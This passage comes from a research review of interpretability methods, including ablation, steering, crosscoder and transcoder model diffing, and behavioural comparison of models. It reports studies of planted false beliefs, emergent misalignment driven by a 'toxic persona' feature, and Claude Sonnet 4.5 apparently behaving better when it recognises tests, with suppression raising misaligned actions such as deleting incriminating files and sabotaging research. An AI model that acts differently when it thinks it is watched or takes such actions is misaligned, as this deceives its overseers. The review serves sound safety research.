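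*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on completing sentences with the name of the person receiving something. Removing a feature for one name reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average. With fifteen such features removed at once, GPT-2 still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts, so the features contributed to the answer, but other pathways were enough to produce it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found the same pattern for single units of a network and calls it "redundancy, not irrelevance". The paper recommends removing a feature's direction, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it.

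Removing one direction may not remove the information it carries. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a network stores an answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the answer perfectly. The network fails if its later layers read the first copy and is unaffected if they read the second. Neither result shows what the network would do without the information.

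Jiang found both patterns in real networks. One small transformer had to track how deeply brackets were nested. It lost nearly a third of its accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. A pretrained model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction. The model lost nearly all its accuracy when Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe worked, as in amnesic probing. The two pretrained models Jiang highlights lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy under this fuller erasure, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

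Researchers disagree about whether to train a new probe after removing a feature, to check for surviving copies of the information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues against it when the aim is to explain a fixed model, because the model's later layers aren't retrained to use a surviving copy. If removing a particular feature causes a large drop in performance, that is good evidence that the model uses the feature, even if a copy survives elsewhere. But a new probe is essential for showing that a model doesn't need a concept, because the experiment has to remove every copy the model might be using.

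### Later layers that compensate

Other parts of a model can also change their output when a component is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they removed one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect in several models after the removal of single attention heads, the smaller units within those layers. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between heads.

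Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest that this happens because some later components always counteract earlier ones, which is a simpler explanation than the model detecting damage and responding to it. Suppose one component adds 5 to the margin for the right answer, and a later component that reads it subtracts 2, leaving a margin of 3. If a researcher removes the first component's signal, the second subtracts nothing. The margin therefore falls by 3, not 5, which makes the second component seem to compensate for the loss.

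They tested this on true-or-false questions in four chat models. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal behind the answer. They varied that signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of 81 later directions, which followed roughly

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary model, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite answer. A negative $\gamma$ means that the direction opposes the signal. Of the 81 directions, 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between, as we would expect if the opposition was already present. But the experiment used a single task and tested directions selected for their connection with words for truth and falsity.

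If they are right, this kind of compensation is a smaller problem for step 3 than it first appears. In the example, the ablation measures how much the model's answer depends on the component, which is 3, even though the component directly contributes 5. It would be wrong, though, to report 3 as everything the component does.

Their analysis also shows that setting a neuron to 0, a common form of ablation, can strengthen the signal the researcher meant to delete. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to 4 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 makes a true statement look more false than any real false statement ($\lambda = -2$), and makes a false statement look even more false. This is less of a problem for dictionary features because they are zero on most text.

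### Other words and other layers

Information in a language model also moves from word to word. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its answer to a related one. For instance, a model that has just said chess is a sport may become more likely to say that it is physically demanding. Across 22 models, the first answer shifted the activations along much the same direction for every topic.

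In the Qwen models, changing the activations at the first answer alone reproduced nearly the whole effect in roughly the first third to two thirds of the layers. In later layers, the same change had much less influence, because the activations at later words already contained information from the answer. Removing the direction from that one word in a late layer would therefore leave most of the effect in place. When Armstrong removed it at every word across a band of layers, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the chat models.

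Later layers can also restore the removed information. Elazar and colleagues found that when they erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to one kind of unwanted response from all 80 layers of a model. These responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but preserved the behaviour.

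### Should researchers steer instead?

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the features that distinguish Gemma 3 4B's ordinary assistant voice from the characters it plays. They chose steering over ablation because of two problems with removing features. They argue that a dictionary often splits one concept over several features, so removing one leaves the others. The model also attends to the same information at several words, so it can rebuild at one word what it has lost at another. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. Steering avoids both problems because it adds a signal instead of trying to remove every copy.

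This is a good reason not to trust a single failed ablation, but it doesn't make steering a test of whether the model uses a feature, as Che and Li's unknown-entity feature showed. If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may have spare copies or may not use the feature, and steering can succeed in either case. Removing a whole family of related features would better distinguish these cases.

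Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted each feature at twice its peak value, which they acknowledge takes activations outside their usual distribution. Their control shows that this can disrupt the output even when the direction is random. Of 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 changed the output consistently enough to pass their test for an effect. Most of these effects had no clear character, and none brought out the assistant's voice or traits, so the control supports their labels for the features that did. But so many random directions passed the test that a consistent effect means little unless its content is also examined.

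### A direction for giving in

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that researchers can predict which ablations will work. Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight Qwen and Llama models factual questions, then challenged the correct answers with remarks such as "Are you certain about that?" Sometimes a model switched to a wrong answer. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between cases where it switched and cases where it kept its correct answer to the same question.

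Under a rule set before any data were collected, a direction counted as usable only if it ranked a case of giving in above a case of holding firm at least 70% of the time, on questions not used to fit it. It also had to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. None of the five models with up to 3 billion parameters passed, but all three larger ones did. In every model, the same procedure found a direction for whether the user had objected, with a perfect score, so the failures weren't due to a broken method.

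They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models:

| Model | Score | Switches to a wrong answer, change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 63% (fail) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 71% (pass) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 78% (pass) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 7B, the rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the smallest model as a negative control. Its direction beat the shuffled labels but failed the 70% test, and removing it had no detectable effect. They conclude that passing the 70% test comfortably predicts whether the model uses a direction, while statistical significance doesn't.

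The negative control is weaker than the paper suggests. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction might matter as much as the one in Qwen 7B. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a drop of that size. Removing random directions from Qwen 7B itself would test more directly whether the drop there was specific to the direction removed. A pattern across three models is also weak evidence for a rule. Qwen 14B passed with 72%, and the paper predicts that removing its direction will have no effect, but that test was postponed because of its cost.

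Elazar and colleagues found no relation between how easily a property can be read from a model and how much the model uses it. However, they compared different properties within one model, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil compared the same behaviour across models. Some properties may be easy to read in every model even though no model uses them, even if models with a stronger signal for a given behaviour usually rely on that signal more.

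### What a positive or negative result supports

If removing a feature changes a behaviour and does no wider damage, the model's behaviour on those inputs depended on the feature. The feature may not be the whole mechanism, though. In Qwen 7B, the behaviour survived the removal in three quarters of cases. When researchers get a positive result, they should compare it with the effect of removing random features that are about equally active, and check that the model still produces sensible output. They should also choose the features on one set of inputs and test them on another.

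*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that removing nine features involved in learning a pattern from examples in the prompt cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6%. The drop was as small as 4.3 points with other kinds of dictionary and other tasks, so the effect depends on how well the dictionary isolates what the model uses. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used similar controls and found that removing features tied to a single token lowered the model's score for that token in all eight combinations of model and dictionary tested.

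A negative result shows only that removing this feature at these places had no effect larger than the experiment could detect. To conclude that the model doesn't use the feature, researchers have to confirm that it was active, remove it at every relevant word and layer, and remove its likely substitutes at the same time. They also need a positive control, such as another feature whose removal does change the behaviour under the same procedure. To conclude that the model doesn't need the concept, they must also show that a new probe can't find it after the removal.

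Removing more features isn't always a safer test, because their effects can cancel. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the percentage of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features removed had opposed the effect of the earlier ones. Testing only the full group would have made it seem much less important than it was.

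## Does a feature that is used explain the difference between the models?

If further experiments showed that GPT-OSS uses its copyright feature to refuse requests, that would complete step 3. Studying GPT-OSS alone cannot establish step 4, the claim that this use of the feature is why the DeepSeek model behaves differently.

Suppose model A refuses 80% of a set of requests and model B refuses 10%, a gap of 70 percentage points. If removing a feature from A lowers its rate to 60%, the feature accounts for 20 of those points. If adding the feature to B raises its rate to 45%, it accounts for 35 points. The two figures can differ, just as adding and removing a feature gave different results within one model. If B also refuses 80% of the requests, there is no difference in refusal rates for the feature to explain.

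### The same behaviour by another route

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) studied three language models of similar size, each trained differently. One task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Mark went to the shop, Mark gave a book to". All three models gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on more than 99% of 500 prompts. Xu then disabled groups of attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured how often each model's top prediction was still the right name.

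| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Those that attend to the previous word | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Those that attend to the recipient's name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Those that attend to the giver's name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia can hardly do the task without its previous-word heads, while the other two models do better without theirs. Someone who had studied only Pythia might expect a model that doesn't rely on such heads to fail, but OLMo is almost as accurate as Pythia. (OLMoE's lower accuracy comes from prompts on which its top prediction isn't a name at all.)

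These are attention heads, not dictionary features, but the lesson should also apply to GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model, which also come from different training processes. Alternative routes are probably less common between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned version starts from the base model's weights.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for small networks. For any network whose units feed back into one another, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs at a chosen moment. In one such pair, no number of behavioural trials at that moment could tell the two networks apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

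### Putting chat features into the base model

Minder and colleagues tested step 4 directly, by measuring how far the features from their crosscoders could turn the base version of Gemma 2 2B into the chat version. They did this in four steps:

1. They took 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies, and ran both models on the text.
2. At the middle layer, they took the base model's activation and added the chat model's contribution for a chosen set $S$ of features:

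$$h_S(x) = h^{base}(x) + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{chat}.$$

3. They put $h_S$ in place of the chat model's own activation and ran the chat model's remaining layers.
4. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-word probabilities and those of the unedited chat model.

The divergence with no features added, $D_0$, is the whole gap. If adding a set of features lowers the divergence to $D_S$, those features close a share $1-D_S/D_0$ of the gap. For example, features that lower it from 1.0 to 0.4 close 60% of the gap.

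First they replaced the base model's version of every feature in the dictionary with the chat model's. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens (they left out the first). The early tokens matter most, since the average gap there is more than three times as large as over whole responses. Once a reply has begun, its opening words probably give either model's activations much of the information about what kind of text comes next.

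They then tested whether the features that looked most specific to the chat model mattered most. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK crosscoder features that looked most specific to it and split them in half by relative norm. The top half closed 50% of the gap in the early tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%.

This is the best evidence so far that exclusivity predicts behaviour, although it supports ranking features by exclusivity more than it supports treating chat-only features as a separate category. Only 134 of the crosscoder's features met the cutoff for chat-only, so the base model has most of the 1,588 features in the top half to some degree. The formula could also put the bottom half at a disadvantage. If the base model already has a feature at half strength, adding the chat model's full contribution brings it to one and a half times the right strength, and the excess is larger for less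 exclusive features.

In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the features that looked more exclusive by relative norm did about as well as the other half, or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same features by latent scaling, their test for features that only look exclusive, the top half did nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. So a measure of exclusivity can predict which features matter, but only after researchers have dealt with the artefacts that make shared features look exclusive.

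### What the dictionary misses

Minder and colleagues also transplanted only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not rebuild. Over full responses, this remainder closed slightly more of the gap than the whole dictionary did, but in the early tokens it closed less than half as much. The dictionary therefore captures much of how a reply begins, but over a whole reply at least as much of the difference between the models lies in activity that no feature represents.

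Two complementary parts can each close about 60% of a gap because, for small changes in activations, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If an edit moves the activations halfway to the chat model's, a quarter of the divergence remains, so each of two identical halves would close 75% of the gap. By the same rule, closing 59% would mean covering only about a third of the distance. The real changes are not small, so this is only a rough guide, but the percentages do make the transplant look more complete than it is.

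Much of the difference is also concentrated at a few token positions. Many of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, so Minder and colleagues ran a version that used the chat model's real activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 in the early tokens, as good as or slightly better than the result from the more chat-specific half of the features. A feature that is active on ordinary words may therefore matter less than one that is active only on the template token before a reply, even if its label sounds more interesting.

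### What the transplant leaves out

The experiment uses the chat model's later layers in every condition, including the one with no features added. Any behaviour that chat training put into those layers is already present in that condition, so it is not part of the gap.

In an experiment described in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, members of the same team replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, one after another. With about half replaced, the model began to follow instructions. At early stages, it answered "Who trained you?" by naming ChatGPT and OpenAI. It gave the right answer, Gemma and Google, only after they had replaced layers 20 to 25. They suspect that the model's identity is encoded in those layers. The crosscoder covers layer 13, so this experiment can't show whether the crosscoder's features account for the difference in answers.

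Next-word probabilities are also a poor measure of behaviour. Suppose the chat model starts its reply with "Sorry" 51% of the time and "Sure" 49%, and an edited model has these probabilities reversed. The KL divergence is only 0.0008, but if both models always choose the most likely word, one refuses and the other complies. Averaging over hundreds of conversations also gives little weight to rare behaviour, which may be what a safety team cares about most. And because the chat model wrote all the replies, the edited model never had to write one itself and only had to predict each next word with the chat model's earlier words to guide it.

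### Dictionaries trained on the differences

The team got better results from a dictionary trained directly on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. It closed 88% of the gap over full responses, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%.

This dictionary had many more chat-specific features, which could have given it an unfair advantage. So the team trained a much smaller one, with 2,304 features, and it still closed 82% of the gap. Its features with a latent-scaling ratio below 0.3, those weak or absent in the base model, closed 37% on their own. Raising the limit to 0.6 brought this to 55%. With the same limits, the crosscoder's features closed only about 10% to 20%.

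The small dictionary accounted for 76% of the variation in the activation differences, but for 82% of their effect on the output. The team suspects that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise with no effect on behaviour. If so, a method that rebuilds activations as accurately as possible will use some of its features to represent that noise.

The increase from 55% to 82% comes from features that are more than 60% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. A list of only exclusive features would omit them all.

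### Comparing computations instead of activations

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoided some of these problems by comparing what two models do with their activations. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering.

They concentrated on the models' feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each word position separately. For each layer, they trained a small network $T$, called a transcoder adapter, so that

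$$\mathrm{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{reasoning}(x).$$

The adapters have 8,192 features per layer, few of which are active at once. Each feature describes a change in the computation. To test the adapters, Hu and colleagues built a hybrid by replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's. The hybrid's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adding the adapters reduced this to between 9% and 14%, depending on how many features were active.

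They also let the hybrid write whole answers to mathematics and science questions, which Minder and colleagues did not do in their transplant. The hybrid showed little sign of reasoning without adapters, but with them it wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy.

Most of the features had no obvious connection with reasoning. A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features and judged that about 48% concerned ordinary language, 37% technical subjects and 8.6% reasoning. So a label that fits the behaviour is a poor guide to which features produce the improvement.

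Hu and colleagues then closely examined the reasoning model's tendency to write "Wait" and go back over its work. They traced this to 4,812 features that promote words of hesitation and 811 that are active at fixed positions in the prompt's format. They tested these features by adding them to the hybrid and removing them from the full set of adapters.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
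| Hybrid without adapters | Close to 0 |
| Hybrid with format features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |
| Hybrid with all adapter features | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation features | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |

Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. This experiment comes closer to completing step 4 than the others, because adding the features produces the behaviour in a model that lacks it, and removing the same features eliminates it from a model that has it. The removal result alone would be unsurprising, since Hu and colleagues chose most of these features because they promote words like "wait".

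Removing both groups cut the length of answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of the four tests. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers and slightly reduced their accuracy. So the model's extra ability mostly doesn't come from writing "Wait". In one example, it wrote "Wait" straight after reaching the correct answer, and Hu and colleagues found no features for checking the answer or being uncertain about it among the causes of that "Wait".

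The method doesn't decompose changes in the attention layers, which the hybrid takes from the reasoning model, and the results come from a single pair of models. Also, although each feature's computation is new, it may be triggered by representations that the base model already has. The hesitation features seem to rely mainly on such representations.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes that point its central argument. It steers a base model with directions for different kinds of reasoning step, and uses a classifier taken from the reasoning model to decide when to apply each one. If the combination performs like the reasoning model, training mostly changed when the model uses mechanisms it already had. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a broader reorganisation of how activity changes over a long answer,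 and reports that transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into base models helps them with hard problems. The two accounts may be compatible, because a change in when old mechanisms operate could easily look like a reorganisation of the whole process.

### Ten models with planted changes

Chat and reasoning training change thousands of things at once, so it is hard to assign a behaviour to any one feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* tests its method on models with much narrower changes, such as a false belief about baking, a preference for cats or a habit of giving reckless financial advice. For each of ten models, the researchers took the three features most skewed towards the fine-tuned version and used them to steer both the original and the fine-tuned version.

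They counted a model as a success if at least one feature produced or suppressed the planted behaviour and was active on matching text. Their crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features had any systematic effect.

In the test's baking example, training had taught one model that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The base model rejected this claim when asked, but agreed with it when steered with the feature.

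So the base model's later layers could already turn activity along this direction into the false claim, even though nobody had trained them to. The base model lacked that activity. This is good evidence for step 4 from the base model's side, though, as with other steering experiments, steering may not work through the same pathway as ordinary behaviour.

The weakest result came from the model that had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers. The feature was clearly connected with that training, because it was most active on similar numbers and on words for cats. But using it to steer the base model only made that model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

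The researchers also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether it would find differences where none exist. Among features that could have been exclusive to one copy, all relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out false differences between models that do differ. The ten tests also had a known answer, and the main runs included the fine-tuning data where it was available. The researchers report that leaving out this data made no qualitative difference.

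### Features that existed before the behaviour

The difference between two models can also lie entirely in features they share. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After training on, for example, wrong advice about car maintenance, the model gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

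They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations while it processed text from its original training, so every feature predates the fine-tuning on bad advice. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. Then they steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

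The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original training taught the model to imitate many characters, and that training on bad advice made some of the worst ones more active. A crosscoder's list of exclusive features could easily have missed the toxic persona feature or presented it as new.

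A large rise in activity was not enough to identify the features that mattered. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase, and none of the nine features above it made the final list of ten. The other nine features on that list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

A shared feature contributes to a difference between two models only if its activity differs and the behaviour depends on it. Ranking by increase tests only the first condition. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, the score for a feature with direction $d$ combines activity and influence:

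$$\delta = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's error in predicting a given answer. The score is high only if the feature is unusually active and makes that answer more likely. They compared the scores for good and bad answers that one misaligned model gave to the same prompts. The 100 features whose scores differed most included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between models. They expect differences in activity to be an even worse guide after broader training, which changes more things at once. Their method needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only explain differences that are already known.

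Misalignment also involved features that became less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that the feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping their answers coherent. But subtracting many of the features that worked best for repairing the misaligned models did little to misalign the original model. Testing only the original model would therefore have suggested that these features were unimportant, while testing only the misaligned models would have suggested that their loss was the whole cause.

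The toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. It also rose in models trained on only 5% bad examples, which scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The rise is a useful early warning for someone deciding whether to continue a training run, but it wrongly predicted misalignment in the 5% models, as far as the tests could detect.

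Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew of the behaviour, another model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 when they measured activity only on the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. However, they still used those prompts later to test what the features do.

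*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where features for villains and gaslighting became more active. But when Minder's team looked for chat-specific features in a dictionary trained on Gemma's base model, they couldn't interpret what they found. They list several possible reasons, including that chat training may change the model too much.

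### Signs of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic made a similar comparison on a commercial model before its release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers used a single dictionary to compare an early version from the later stages of training with the final one, looking for features whose activity had risen. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that rose most. The model also became more likely to remark that it was being tested. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it represented these situations as artificial.

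To find out, the researchers suppressed fourteen directions one at a time, including four of the features that had grown. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model took a misaligned action, such as deleting incriminating files.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, most effective suppression | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |

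Most of the directions had smaller effects. On a third test, about financial crime, misaligned actions stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. Suppressing ten random features on the first test produced no misaligned actions.

The most effective suppression undid most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the artificial temptations, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. The first effect is probably larger than what these representations normally contribute, because the researchers chose steering strengths to maximise the effect while keeping the answers coherent, and the table reports the best of fourteen results. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some but not all of the improvement.

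The researchers then checked whether the features predicted behaviour without any steering. They used the early version because the final one mentioned being tested so often that too few other answers remained. From 1,000 answers, they excluded those in which the model said it was being tested. In the rest, the activity of the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Predictions were even less accurate when the researchers measured activity on the prompt alone, before the model answered.

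The features grew during training, and suppressing some of them increased misconduct, but they explained little of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on another. They could still explain more of the difference between versions, because a feature that is about equally active on every test can lower the overall rate of misconduct without predicting which answers will be bad. In a later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

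## Do internal comparisons predict behaviour better than testing behaviour?

The researchers in the last section always ended up checking a feature against what the models wrote or were likely to write. Someone who only wants to know how two models will act could instead start by giving both the same prompts, describing how their answers differ, and testing each description on new prompts.

Testing behaviour directly doesn't require showing that one model lacks a representation or that the other uses it. It also works on models whose weights are secret. However, it misses any difference that the chosen prompts don't bring out. Internal comparison could find such differences, as it arguably did with refusals to reproduce copyrighted material.

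### Comparing answers

Kempf and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In their baseline method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis such as "model A gives shorter answers". They discarded a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model.

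They compared this baseline with a method that uses an SAE for a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. The method runs Llama on the prompts and the two models' answers, counts how often each of Llama's features is active on each model's answers, and turns the largest differences into hypotheses. Because the method doesn't use the two models' own activations, this comparison can't show whether internals predict behaviour better than outputs do.

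Kempf and colleagues want hypotheses to generalise, to be interesting and to have a suitable level of abstraction. To measure generalisation, a judge model reads 500 new pairs of answers and decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. The judge doesn't know which model the hypothesis favours. If $n_+$ of $n$ verdicts agree with the hypothesis and $n_-$ contradict it, then

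$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}.$$

Earlier work had used a single score, equivalent to $(n_+-n_-)/n$. This score is 0.1 both for a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and for one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first could be a valuable warning, but the second is little better than chance.

For the other two criteria, three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings. A hypothesis about punctuation gets a low abstraction score, and one about giving unethical advice gets a high one. These are some of the average results:

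| Measure | Models compared | Baseline | SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency | Gemma and a fine-tuned version | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness | Qwen and a fine-tuned version | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | Gemma and a fine-tuned version | 4.17 | 2.71 |

On the two fine-tuned models, both methods averaged more than 87% accuracy. The methods differed consistently only in how abstract their findings were. With the Gemini models, for example, the baseline reported that the newer version uses more tables, whereas the SAE method reported that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. Most of the differences were dull, and average interestingness ratings were at most 2.7 out of 5.

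The Qwen model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The baseline's hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). The baseline also detected that the model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens on average instead of 496, which the SAE method missed.

Both methods failed on the Gemma model, which researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It makes this assumption when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a female user, and the difference between the two was not significant. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

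### How many proposed differences hold up?

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, report confirmation rates. They group prompts by subject and have a language model propose one difference between the two models for each group, usually from 20 pairs of answers. A second language model is then given this hypothesis and new answers, one at a time, without being told which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits each of the two models under the hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as confirmed if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of confirmations that are false to 5%.

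When they gave a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run. They then tried it on three models that other researchers' techniques had altered. The table gives the number of confirmed hypotheses, averaged over three runs and rounded:

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 proposed) | Text completion (50 proposed) | Common misconceptions (15 proposed) |
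|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reasoning model's output | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Direct edits to ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The zero suggests that the method doesn't confirm differences where there are none. One of the edited model's ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and afterwards the model often described entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard yes-or-no personality test had found almost no change in this model. So comparing outputs can also find differences that nobody would have thought to test for.

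A confirmed difference can still be slight. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, the confirmed hypotheses would let the judge tell a random pair of completions apart only about 59% of the time. Pope and colleagues also point out that a hypothesis can pass even if parts of it are wrong, as long as enough of it is right for the judge to tell completions apart.

### Agents that choose their own questions

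These methods depend on a fixed set of prompts. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an agent that writes its own prompts. It starts from one ordinary request and has up to ten turns to question both models, and it can get up to five answers from each model at a time. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it finds strong evidence otherwise, and to look for prompts that would refute its hypothesis.

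Fifty runs produced nearly fifty findings, which the team says held up in spot checks. When the agent compared two identical models, it rarely reported a difference. These results are encouraging, but they're weaker evidence than a confirmation rate on unseen prompts, because the same agent proposed and validated each finding. The team expects that separating the two jobs would reduce false positives.

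Some of the findings would matter to users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. Other findings were just odd. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne.

The team also planted behaviours with known triggers. In one test, a model replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent discovered this and estimated the limit at about 175 characters, which is close. It was generally better at identifying a difference than at working out when it occurred. This is a serious limitation for predicting behaviour, which requires knowing both. Comparing two models did help with subtle changes, such as a different style of indenting code, where the agent almost always did better than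 a similar agent that could question only the altered model.

The agent also missed the gender assumption in the Gemma model, although it could have asked about wedding clothes. Instead, it reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and missing disclaimers. The team attributes this to the test model, whose side effects are more noticeable than its intended quirk. That may be fair, but a reviewer of a real model could easily face the same problem of finding one important difference among dozens of unimportant ones.

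### What activation differences add

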